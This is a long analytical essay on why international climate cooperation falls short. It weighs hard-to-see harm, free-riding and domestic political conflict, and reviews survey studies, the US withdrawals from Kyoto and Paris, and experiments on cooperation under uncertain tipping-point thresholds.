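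Worry about one danger can also reduce worry about another. When researchers gave Argentine farmers a forecast of bad weather, the farmers worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risks had not changed. People who worry often take one precaution and then stop. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming might change their irrigation, protect themselves against falling crop prices or lobby the government, but rarely did more than one of these. Signing a weak treaty might reassure governments and voters in the same way, though that is speculation.

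Delay makes matters worse because a fuel tax raises prices within weeks, while most of the warming it prevents would have come decades later, under another government. Weber also points out that people discount the near future much more steeply than the far future. They strongly dislike waiting from today until next year, but hardly care whether something happens in five years or six. A government can therefore easily promise large emissions cuts by 2050 and still find this year's share too expensive.

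#### Organised doubt

Some companies and campaigners worked to keep the science looking unsettled. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced much of this effort to a small group of scientists, some of whom had earlier worked with the tobacco industry. These scientists didn't need to prove that the climate was safe, because a politician could reasonably wait for more research as long as the question seemed open.

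*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, and on average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was, so climate harm was hard to see at least partly because Exxon deliberately obscured it.

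The campaign's effect is harder to judge. In a 2025 experiment, *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation*, some participants read a message denying climate change and others read one describing the scientific consensus. The denial message made left-wing women and right-wing men less willing to join in collective action, but it made no difference to right-wing women or left-wing men. Decades of advertising and lobbying could have had a much larger effect than one message in an experiment. Exxon also had profits to protect, which suggests that spreading doubt was partly a tactic in a dispute over who would pay.

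#### No event that forces a decision

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two conventions on nuclear accidents, one on warning other countries and one on sending help. Both were easy to obey, which must have helped, but the explosion also made it awkward to do nothing. Climate negotiators have had no equivalent of Chernobyl or the ozone hole. Each flood or fire is one among many, and the climate convention's members meet every year, so they can always leave a hard decision for the next meeting.

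### Whether extreme weather changes minds

Weber expected the problem to correct itself as people experienced more of the damage, though perhaps too late to prevent the worst of it. Researchers have since tested this prediction many times, and it has held up rather badly.

*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion. Of these, 59 reported some direct effect of weather on opinion, but its size varied widely. The link was most consistent when people described their own experience, appearing in 27 of 32 papers. But people who already worry about climate change are more likely to remember the weather as unusual. The few studies that compared changes in opinion over time with measured local temperatures found little or no effect.

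Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, avoided part of this problem by using a British survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, at dates unrelated to the weather. Extreme heat raised concern about climate change by about 3 per cent, and the effect faded within two to three months, roughly as the card experiment would lead us to expect. Over about six years, however, concern grew about 2 points less on a 100-point scale among people who had lived through the most hot spells than among similar people who had lived through none. The difference was largest among homeowners and people who had been more concerned to begin with. Sansone suggests that people with a lot to lose may play down a threat to spare themselves anxiety.

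Votes seem to follow a similar pattern. In Australia, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues compared the weather in different postcodes from 2013 to 2022 with beliefs, votes and solar panel installations. *Study shows disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action* (Darnell, 2026) reports that disasters briefly shifted beliefs and votes, while longer periods of unusual weather did not. The most encouraging result is in *Climate change experiences raise environmental concerns and promote Green voting* (Hoffmann, Muttarak and colleagues, 2022), which combined opinion surveys from 34 European countries with election results from 28. Heat and dry spells raised environmental concern and the Green vote by a sizeable amount, but the effect depended on regional income. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that such experiences increase support for climate action only in favourable economic conditions.

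#### Connecting the weather with the climate

People can see the harm from a flooded street, but not its cause. Cologna and colleagues therefore asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how much they thought climate change had worsened extreme weather where they lived, and how strongly they supported five climate policies. They also estimated the share of each country's population that had been exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather.

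People who blamed climate change for extreme weather supported the policies more. Exposure to five of the seven kinds of weather made no difference to support. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both links disappeared when the researchers allowed for land area and general belief in climate change. These results fit the perception explanation fairly well, since they suggest that the harm matters politically once people recognise its cause. However, as Cologna and colleagues acknowledge, people who already favour climate policy may be quicker to blame the climate for a storm. The exposure figures also cover whole countries, so they don't measure whether people's support changes when their own houses flood.

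In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026) had 1,451 Americans choose between options that differed in the bonus they received and the carbon emitted. Emission certificates made the carbon consequences real. The odds of a climate-friendly choice were about twice as high for Democrats as for Republicans, and extreme weather in a participant's county over the previous month did not change this gap. Participants who blamed climate change for extreme weather paid more attention to the carbon figures and made greener choices, but it is unclear whether the belief came first.

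#### From concern to law

Extreme weather does little to change minds and even less to change policy. Rowan's *Extreme weather and climate policy* examined local, national and international policies between 1990 and 2018 and found that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters led to reforms that cut emissions. In *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action on climate change*, Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues (2024) found no change in how much attention politicians in nine European countries paid to environmental policy after such events.

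Severe damage may even slow climate legislation. In *Defocusing disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) studied the exceptional storms that hit Western Europe in 1990. Concern about global warming then rose most in the countries with the heaviest losses, but those countries increased their output of climate laws the least over the next two decades. Luxembourg lost about 3 per cent of its GDP, and the share of its people who were seriously concerned rose by 30 per cent, yet it was the only country in the sample that did not pass climate laws more often than before. Galanis and colleagues suggest that rebuilding uses up the money needed to cut emissions, so a disaster could make climate harm easier to see while leaving less money to prevent it. They present the case as an illustration rather than proof, because the sample is small and counting laws reveals little about how strict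 they are.

### Wide but shallow concern

Most people say they want action on climate change. Peter Andre and three colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022 for the University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey*. Of those interviewed, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study of 63 countries, found that belief in climate change averaged 86 per cent and support for climate policies averaged 72 per cent. This level of agreement makes it hard to argue that treaties are weak because the public cannot see a problem.

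Defenders of the perception explanation can reply that many people will tell an interviewer they care, but don't feel threatened enough to pay much or change their vote. The income question was easy to say yes to, because its full wording, given in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, didn't specify who would collect the money, what it would pay for or whether anyone else would contribute. Andre and colleagues warned against treating the answers as support for specific policies in an interview with Evans (2024), *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*.

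Support does fall when the cost becomes visible. In Cologna and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent strongly supported protecting forests and land and 75 per cent more sustainable energy, but only 29 per cent strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Voters also tend to put other issues ahead of climate change. *Australian voters' attitudes to climate action and their social-political determinants* reports that 52 per cent of respondents called it important to their vote in 2019, but only 13 per cent called it the most important issue. *The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe* (D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca, 2025) suggests that war and energy prices may have displaced environmental concerns after 2022, as one would expect if people have a limited capacity for worry.

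In the most direct test, Kevin Tiede and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one experiment, 37 per cent said they were willing to give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF. When the researchers gave them the chance, 4 per cent did (Milligan, 2026, *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*). Tiede cautioned that more people might have given with more time or a choice of recipient.

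This gap between stated concern and willingness to pay supports the perception explanation less than it seems to. A donation to WWF is a voluntary payment towards a public good, so people who refuse to donate may be free-riding. Someone could be very worried about the climate, gladly accept a tax that everyone had to pay, and still see no point in giving away 1 per cent of their income alone. The low support for fuel taxes is harder to explain this way, because everyone who buys fuel would have to pay them. But a national tax doesn't bind other countries, so voters might still oppose it because they expect those countries to free-ride.

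People may also hold back, even when they can see the harm clearly, because they don't realise how many others are willing to help. Andre and colleagues' respondents underestimated the share of their compatriots who would give 1 per cent by 26 percentage points on average. In 110 of the 125 countries, most people thought that only a minority were willing. This could matter a good deal because, as Carattini, Levin and Tavoni (2017) describe in *Cooperation in the climate commons*, many people contribute to a public good only if they expect others to do so. Still, correcting the mistake seems to achieve little by itself. When Tiede and colleagues told participants that 68 per cent of people were willing to give, more of them said that they were willing too, but there was no clear effect on donations.

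### Harm that people see but others bear

Suppose a town pumps its sewage into a river and kills the fish in the next town downstream. Everybody upstream may know this and still not want to pay for a treatment plant. The harm is already easy to see, so the problem is one of incentives, and more research or better photographs would change nothing unless the upstream town cared about its neighbours.

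Discussions of climate change often confuse free-riding with hard-to-see harm, especially when they describe the harm as "distant". Norwegians who don't know that warming endangers farmers in Bangladesh have a problem of perception, but those who know and would rather keep their money don't. Likewise, delay makes harm hard to see only when people don't know what will happen or when. If they know and still leave the damage to their grandchildren, they are free-riding over time in Nordhaus's sense. Clearer information could even make a rich country less willing to act, if it showed that most of the victims would be elsewhere.

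Andre and colleagues found that people in more vulnerable countries were more willing to give 1 per cent of their income. In the richest fifth of countries, an average of 62 per cent were willing, compared with 69 per cent globally. Both explanations can account for this, because people in vulnerable countries see and bear more of the damage. Asked by Evans why people in richer countries were less willing, Andre and colleagues suggested that they expect giving up fossil fuels to cost them more and have more resources to cope with the damage. These self-interested reasons would remain even if everyone saw the harm clearly.

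The pandemic raises the same difficulty. The lockdowns of 2020 followed visible harm, but they also protected the people who bore their burdens, so they don't show that visibility made the difference. Vaccine purchases come closer to separating the effect of visible harm from that of self-interest. In early 2021, deaths in poorer countries were as well documented as any climate damage has been, but rich countries still bought most of the first doses for themselves.

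## The case that conflict inside countries explains more than either

The usual models of free-riding treat each country as a single actor with one set of costs and benefits. But a carbon tax that costs a country little overall can still close a coal mine, and the mine's owners and workers will fight it. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that such fights explain climate policy better than free-riding does, because what a government does depends on whether the policy's domestic winners or losers have more power.

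Suppose a cut in emissions would cost a country's coal industry 3 and save everyone else in the country 5, through less climate damage and cleaner air. The country gains 2 even if no other country acts, so it has no reason to free-ride. But a government that gives the coal industry's losses twice the weight of other people's gains will refuse the cut even if everybody knows the figures, because it counts the loss as 6 and the gain as 5. A government can easily weigh them this way when the loss falls on a few thousand people who will lobby and vote over it, and the gain is spread across millions who barely notice. A country with many wind turbine factories and no coal might instead cut more than its national interest requires.

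### Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence

Aklin and Mildenberger compared what governments had done with what they took each theory to predict.

| Situation | If fear of free-riding drives policy | If conflict at home drives policy |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries cut more or less | Governments respond in kind | Governments mostly follow their own politics |
| A major emitter pulls out | Others scale back | Others carry on unless power shifts at home |
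| No treaty restrains free-riders | Governments hold back | Governments act where supporters of climate policy are strong |

By 1995, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark all had carbon taxes, although no treaty yet set binding targets. The United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, and the EU then built its emissions trading system, which makes power stations and factories hold a permit for every ton they emit. Aklin and Mildenberger counted the climate policies that governments adopted before and after 2001, and found no drop after the American decision.

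Policy counts are a poor measure of how strict the policies are. The trading system is also a less clear case than the taxes, because Aklin and Mildenberger themselves credit Kyoto with prompting it, according to BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*. So the treaty probably did affect European policy, though not by stopping the largest emitter from free-riding.

#### What voters want from other countries

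Aklin and Mildenberger cite American surveys in which more than 60 per cent of respondents supported international cooperation on climate change whatever other countries did. They concede that other survey findings point towards reciprocity. In experiments that Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published in 2013, for example, people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred climate agreements with more members. That preference doesn't have to come from a fear of free-riders, since an agreement with more members also does more good. *The social dilemma of climate policy* found that even people worried about climate change hesitated to support local policies if they thought citizens of other countries opposed such policies, which is harder to explain without reciprocity.

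Promises from abroad can also increase support for climate policy. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries to see how people respond to foreign governments' pledges. Only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy. If voters mainly feared free-riders, one would expect offers of the form "we will if you will" to have worked too. But the result also means that voters respond to what other countries promise, which counts against the idea that only domestic politics matters.

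#### The Senate in 1997 and Bush in 2001

The United States is the best-known case of a country apparently refusing to act because others would free-ride. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The senators opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without binding developing ones over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

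Aklin and Mildenberger read the archives as showing that the vote reflected the interests of American fossil fuel producers and heavy users more than a fear of foreign free-riders. Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state. Supporters of a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution, which they interpreted loosely, so the unanimous vote is a poor measure of what senators wanted.

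During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush promised to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. In March 2001 he dropped that promise and rejected Kyoto in a single letter to four senators, complaining that the treaty exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would hurt the economy. Aklin and Mildenberger attribute the reversal to industry lobbying. The dropped promise supports their reading, because China had no more opportunity to free-ride in March than during the campaign, but industry had the new administration's attention once the election was over.

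Still, lobbyists would hardly have kept mentioning China and India if nobody had cared about free-riding. Some of their own fears depended on what other countries did. A steelmaker worries about a carbon price mainly when its foreign competitors don't pay one, because production may then move abroad, which economists call leakage. The steelmaker's lobbying is domestic politics, but the company would have much less to complain about if every country had the same carbon price.

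### Do free-riding models predict reciprocity?

The political scientists Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg (2023) objected in *Comment* that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested the wrong predictions. They argued that standard models of collective action don't imply that governments reciprocate or that they do nothing without a treaty. If they are right, the carbon taxes of the 1990s and Europe's persistence after 2001 are not evidence about whether free-riding matters.

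*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025) explains that in models where each further emissions cut is worth less than the last, a government should do less when others do more, and vice versa. By that logic, other countries should have increased their efforts when the United States left Kyoto. Melnick adds that free-riding between countries can coexist with conflict inside each of them.

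The small-treaty model supports Kennard and Schnakenberg. A country outside any treaty abates *b*/*c*, its own benefit from each unit divided by the rate at which its costs rise, so every country abates somewhat even without a treaty. That amount doesn't depend on what others do, so a country acting alone has no reason to change how much it abates when the United States pulls out.

Aklin and Mildenberger's prediction does follow from other versions of the theory. In a repeated game where any violation ends cooperation, a major defection should make the others stop. But Kyoto had not yet come into force in 2001, so there was little cooperation to end. Different versions of free-riding theory therefore predict that the remaining countries will do more, less or the same. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, but a theory that allows all three responses is hard to test by watching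 how governments respond to each other.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) addressed the objection in *Reply*, whose subtitle refers to "the persistent absence of empirical evidence for free-riding". Their complaint is fair, because showing that the carbon taxes don't refute free-riding doesn't show that free-riding caused anything.

#### Whether countries do as little as the formula predicts

The formula also predicts how much a country will do alone, which is a better test. Sweden had about 1 per cent of the world economy in 1991, so by Nordhaus's rule its carbon price should have been about 1 per cent of the efficient one. Even at an efficient price of 100 dollars a ton, the highest in Nordhaus's simulations, Sweden would have charged only about 1 dollar. It charged 250 kronor, or roughly 40 dollars.

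The tax cost Sweden less than that figure suggests, because the government also cut older energy taxes, gave industry a lower rate and used the revenue from the wider reform to reduce income taxes. But even a quarter of the headline rate would have been ten times the prediction. Free-riding is compatible with Sweden having a carbon tax, but hard to reconcile with one so high.

Sweden might be unusual, so it helps to look at more countries. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, applied the same reasoning to population. If countries differ only in population, self-interested governments should set carbon prices in proportion to it, so China's would be about 140 times Sweden's. Letting countries form a treaty makes the expected gap larger, because at most two join, typically the two largest.

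The researchers then compared the average carbon prices of 195 countries, mostly for 2020, with their populations. They found no significant relationship, and the estimate was slightly negative. Leaving out China and India, or looking only at Europe, made no difference. Population also didn't matter among the 40 countries with a carbon price, even after allowing for income, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

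This is probably the best direct evidence against the claim that free-riding is the main obstacle, but carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy. The United States had no national carbon price in 2020, though it did have fuel-economy rules and subsidies for solar power. The result also doesn't establish that conflict at home is the real obstacle. Schmidt and colleagues mention several other possible obstacles, including leakage, worries about competitiveness and weak public support.

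Other studies they cite do point towards domestic conflict. Kornek and colleagues surveyed experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC, who rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle. Most of the other options got high ratings from more experts than free-riding did. Levi and colleagues found that fossil fuel consumption was a key barrier to carbon pricing, but also that good government and public belief in climate change were the best predictors of a high carbon price, so perception seems to matter as well.

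#### Governments that follow each other

Melnick examined the climate laws that 199 countries and the EU passed between 1990 and 2024. A country was more likely to pass one if other countries had passed many the year before, even after allowing for each country's own trend. The strictness of climate policies followed the same pattern. Melnick stresses that these are correlations. A new report or a fall in the price of solar panels could have prompted many governments to act at once.

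Melnick therefore also compared the months before and after two American elections. If governments make up for each other's efforts, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. A country's likelihood of passing a climate law in a given month fell slightly after Trump's victory, though this could easily have been chance. It rose by about 7 percentage points after Biden's, compared with an average of about 12 per cent. The pandemic complicates the 2020 comparison, but the increase remained when Melnick allowed for differences between months and for trends within countries.

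Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other. A country that spends heavily on clean energy shows that it expects the investment to pay off, which makes others more confident about doing the same. Governments may still be tempted to free-ride, but the encouragement can outweigh the temptation. The result also counts against Aklin and Mildenberger's argument that governments act regardless of what others do.

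### Owners with everything to lose

Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale developed the idea of domestic conflict in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021). They divide the opposing sides by what they own. Oil fields, coal mines and gas-fired power stations lose value when climate policy gets stricter, while beach houses, ski resorts and farms in dry regions lose value when the climate gets worse. Either side's assets could become worthless, so each may come to see the dispute as a matter of survival.

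This helps explain why opponents of climate policy fight so hard. A coal company can't use its mine for another business, and a policy that is cheap for the country may wipe out the company. Owners of beach houses have had less reason to organise, because most of their loss lies in the future and a national climate law would prevent only a little of it.

But the balance can change. If a government closes some coal mines, fewer owners and workers remain to oppose the next law, and a new solar industry may lobby for it. Climate damage could also turn homeowners and insurers into a stronger lobby, although storms and heat have so far done little to help climate laws pass. Colgan, Green and Hale expect the conflict to worsen as losses grow, and to spread to trade between countries whose policies diverge.

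In *Focus Less on Collective Action, More on Delayed Benefits and Concentrated Opponents*, the legal scholar Edward Parson makes a similar diagnosis and recommends combining emissions cuts with measures that bring immediate benefits, starting where fossil fuel companies have less influence, and designing policies that divide those companies. *Global Climate Policy beyond the Paris Agreement* argues that the UN climate rules pay too little attention to obstruction because their designers saw climate change as a problem of collective action.

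### The American exit as a fresh test

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement is another chance to see how governments respond when a major emitter leaves. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* estimates that other countries together pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 times as many cuts as the United States, depending on the year and the method. At the low end of that range, the United States had promised more than a quarter of all pledged cuts, though it produces only about a tenth of the world's emissions.

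By June 2026, no other country had followed the United States out of the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said the talks would not slow down. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that emissions growth slowed in 2025 among the G20, a group of major economies, with the United States as the main exception. American emissions rose by 133 megatons, far more than any other country's, according to the Associated Press. But one year's emissions mostly reflect earlier investments and the weather, so they reveal little about how governments reacted to the U.S. exit.

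Policies are a better guide, and several large emitters have weakened theirs. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) lists some of the changes and notes that Britain and Japan have continued with their plans. The reasons in the table are the ones governments gave publicly.

| | What changed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Dropped the carbon charge on consumers and a planned cap on oil and gas emissions | The charge had become too divisive; the country needed to develop its energy industry |
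| EU | Softened its phase-out of petrol cars and weakened some methane rules | Help for struggling industries |
| New Zealand | Sharply lowered its methane target | Protecting farmers and food exports |
| Brazil | Moved to expand offshore oil drilling | Oil revenue would help to pay for clean energy |

These reasons are mostly about voters, industries and jobs at home, as Aklin and Mildenberger would expect. Some of the disputes also began well before the American exit; Canadians had been arguing about the carbon charge for years. But it would be inconsistent to take these governments at their word after dismissing Bush's complaint about China and India as a cover for lobbying. A government that no longer sees why it should act when the Americans don't may prefer to say that it is protecting farmers.

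Some officials linked the retreat to Washington. Nepal's finance minister, Swarnim Waglé, told Gelles and Friedman that other countries also retreat when the United States seems to withdraw. Others said that a large polluter's return to fossil fuels makes it easier for the rest to play down climate change. That resembles Melnick's learning effect in reverse, with governments losing confidence or political cover. None of this suggests that other countries tried to make up for the missing American cuts.

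#### Indonesia

In January 2025, Indonesia's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, clearly appealed to reciprocity when he asked why a country like Indonesia should comply with the Paris Agreement if the United States would not. ANTARA (2025) reported his comparison of the average American, who emits about 13 tons of carbon a year, with the average Indonesian, who emits 3. Table.Media's *After US withdrawal* (2025) noted that New Zealand's liberals were also questioning the agreement.

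But Hashim also complained that Indonesia had not received a single dollar of the 20 billion that rich countries had promised two years earlier to help it move away from coal, according to Nugraha and Yin. His government did not follow his lead. The environment ministry backed the agreement within a week, according to AFP's *Indonesia backs climate deals after envoy's Paris skepticism* (2025). The energy minister also reaffirmed the country's commitment to cutting emissions, but "with great caution", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia remains committed to reducing emissions* (2025).

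A year later, Indonesia signed a trade deal with the United States that set aside 15 billion dollars for fossil fuel imports. According to Human Rights Watch's *US ‘Energy Dominance Agenda’ Drives Indonesia Trade Deal* (2026), the deal is part of a wider American effort to sell more fossil fuels abroad. So a powerful country that leaves a treaty can stop contributing and also use trade to make it harder for other countries to cut emissions.

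The war with Iran disrupted oil and gas supplies, which gave countries a selfish reason to move away from fossil fuels, and Pakistan reported a jump in electric vehicle sales. The war also led some countries to burn more coal or oil in place of gas from the Middle East. AsiaOne reported both effects. Because the war affected energy use in both directions, it would be unwise to credit or blame the American exit for everything that changed in 2026.

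### How conflict at home affects costs and perceptions

An industry that wants to stop a carbon tax can exaggerate what the tax would cost and play down the harm it would prevent. Oil companies did both by warning of lost jobs and encouraging doubt about the science. Suppose an emissions cut would cost a country 4 and save it 6. If lobbyists persuade the government that the cost is 5 and the saving only 4, it will refuse a cut that would have paid for itself. An observer could easily mistake this for free-riding, because the government says the cut costs too much, or for an honest failure to see the harm.

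Conflict at home also best explains sudden changes of policy. The United States joined the Paris Agreement, left it, rejoined and left again within about ten years. Each reversal followed a change of party in the White House, while the damage from climate change and the cost of clean energy did not swing back and forth in that time.

Domestic conflict explains less well why nearly every government does too little, including many with hardly any coal or oil to protect. Here free-riding seems to have shaped the domestic conflict itself. Take the earlier example of a cut that costs a country 10 and prevents 100 of damage worldwide, only 2 of it at home. The people who would pay have 10 at stake, while the citizens who would benefit have 2. The other 98 would go to foreigners, who can't vote there and have little influence over its government. If the whole benefit fell at home, many more people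 would have a reason to oppose the coal industry.

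## What uncertainty about harm does to cooperation

In the model with 100 equal countries, better science hardly helps governments to cooperate on climate change, though it should if they do too little because they can't see the harm clearly. Each government abates more when it sees more harm, but a treaty still keeps only three members.

Suppose governments notice only half the harm. They will abate 50 units, or 53 if three of them form a treaty. If they learn about the other half, they will abate 100, or 106 with a treaty. Since the best total is 10,000, perfect information closes about half a per cent of the gap. Governments would reach 10,000 without cooperating only if each believed the harm was 100 times worse than it is.

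The gap is smaller in a world with a few large economies. Nordhaus estimates that even if self-interested governments saw all the harm, they would set carbon prices averaging only 12 per cent of the efficient level, so if they saw half of it, they would set them at about 6 per cent.

All of this assumes that every ton of emissions does the same damage. Some of the damage may come suddenly, for example once an ice sheet passes the point of irreversible collapse. Clearer information could matter much more in that case.

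### A catastrophe at a known point

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) added a threshold to the treaty model. One example has 20 countries, with *b* and *c* both equal to 1. If damage were only gradual, each country would abate 1 unit acting alone and 20 units if all of them cooperated. But a catastrophe will strike unless they abate 600 units in total, or 30 each.

If the other 19 countries each abate 30 units, the last one can do the same and prevent the catastrophe, or drop back to 1 unit and set it off. Dropping back saves it 449.5 in abatement costs but adds 29 in gradual damage, a net gain of 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost it more than that, it abates its 30 units. All 20 countries can then stay in a self-enforcing treaty, because any country that left would set off the catastrophe and lose more than it gained. This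 is a coordination game, and the treaty only has to assure each country that the others will act.

Countries may fail to cooperate even when they know the threshold. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country more than 50. But if it would cost each between 50 and 420.5, each country still gains by leaving the work to others.

Governments may also be unsure how bad the catastrophe would be (impact uncertainty) or at what point it would begin (threshold uncertainty). Barrett predicted that impact uncertainty would make no difference, because governments could act on the average loss they expected, but that threshold uncertainty would usually bring back the prisoners' dilemma.

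### The poker-chip experiment

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested these predictions on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. Ten groups of ten students played each of four versions of a game. The instructions did not mention the climate.

Each player had 11 euros, enough to buy ten cheap poker chips at 0.10 euros each and ten expensive ones at 1 euro each. Players kept whatever they didn't spend. Every chip paid 0.05 euros to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost money. The loss came out of a separate 20 euros if necessary, so that nobody ended up in debt.

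In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of 15 euros. In the other versions, the loss was uncertain (10 to 20 euros), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. A computerised spinning wheel picked the uncertain values after the players had made their choices. Each player first proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, then bought chips once.

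| What was uncertain | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | All ten avoided it |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | Catastrophe certain in nine, 93% likely in one |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | Catastrophe certain in seven, 80 to 91% likely in three |

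When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two failures, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When players didn't know the threshold, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups. It was at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, and it happened in all four when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference.

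#### Why the players stopped paying

With a known threshold, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs 6 euros. If the other nine players buy their share, a player who buys nothing saves 6 euros but loses 15 euros in the catastrophe and 0.75 euros in payments that the missing chips would have brought. A player who trusts the others to buy their share therefore does better by buying one too.

When the threshold is uncertain, each chip between the hundredth and the two-hundredth lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 0.15 euros to every player, on top of the usual 0.05. An expensive chip therefore returns 0.20 euros to its buyer and 2 euros to the group.

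The group does best by buying all 200 chips, which leaves each player with 10 euros besides the reserve. But if nine players buy all their chips and the tenth buys only the cheap ones, the tenth ends up with 18 euros. If all ten buy only the cheap ones for the same reason, the group has 100 chips, too few to reduce the danger at all. Even a cheap chip then costs its buyer more than it returns, so a selfish player would buy none.

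Most players who didn't know the threshold were not that selfish. Around three in ten bought nothing, but slightly more bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the cheap price. They made bolder proposals than the players who knew the threshold, but then bought about half as many chips. About four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98 per cent of the players who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

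The finding on impact uncertainty is easy to overstate. When players knew the threshold, paying a fair share made sense as long as the loss was above 5.25 euros. The smallest possible loss was 10, so no spin of the wheel could have made a player regret joining a successful group. The experiment didn't test the kind of disagreement governments have about climate damage. Their views differ by much more than a factor of two, and some may doubt that a catastrophe would hurt their own country enough to justify the cost.

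### How precisely people must know the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. They compared five versions of the game, with 100 students in each, keeping the loss at 15 euros and the average threshold at 150 chips.

If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of *R* chips, each chip in that range lowers a player's expected loss by 15/*R* euros. An expensive chip pays for itself when

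15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that *R* can be at most 15.8. The model therefore predicts success when the range is 10 chips wide and failure when it is 20.

| Possible thresholds | What a one-euro chip in the range returns to its buyer | Outcome in ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15.05 euros for the last chip needed | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 1.55 euros | Four avoided it for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
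| 140 to 160 | 0.80 euros | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0.55 euros | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.20 euros | None avoided it; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range by only five chips at each end turned partial success into complete failure. The exact width at which cooperation fails depends on the prices in the game, so it isn't a standard for climate science. But the result suggests that a modest improvement in knowledge may achieve nothing if the remaining range is still too wide.

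Countries can still cooperate when the threshold is more uncertain, if the catastrophe is bad enough. In Barrett's example of 20 countries, suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 500 and 700 instead of exactly at 600. By his payoffs, the catastrophe must then cost each country about 6,800, rather than 421, before every country will do enough to rule it out. (His published table gives 11,560, which seems to be more than the payoffs require.) For the group as a whole, ruling it out is worthwhile once it would cost each country 113. Between 113 and about 6,800, then, countries would all agree that they should rule out the catastrophe, but they would not do enough to rule it out.

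Climate science is far from this precise. One well-known estimate, which Barrett and Dannenberg use as an example, puts the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Scientists may be able to narrow such ranges by watching for early warnings, since some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point. But these signals can fail to appear before a real threshold, or appear when there isn't one. They also become clearer as the threshold gets closer, when there may be little time left to cut emissions.

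### Unknown odds and late warnings

Governments negotiate repeatedly and can see what the others have done. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) therefore had 180 students play a ten-round game. Each member of a six-person group had 40 euros and could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund each round. If the fund ended below the threshold, players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

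Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 euros. Others knew only that it was one of 13 equally likely values from 0 to 240 euros. A third set didn't even know the odds, which economists call ambiguity. For these groups, the researchers sent a student to another room to distribute 52 balls across the possible values, without telling the student what the balls were for, and later drew the threshold from those balls.

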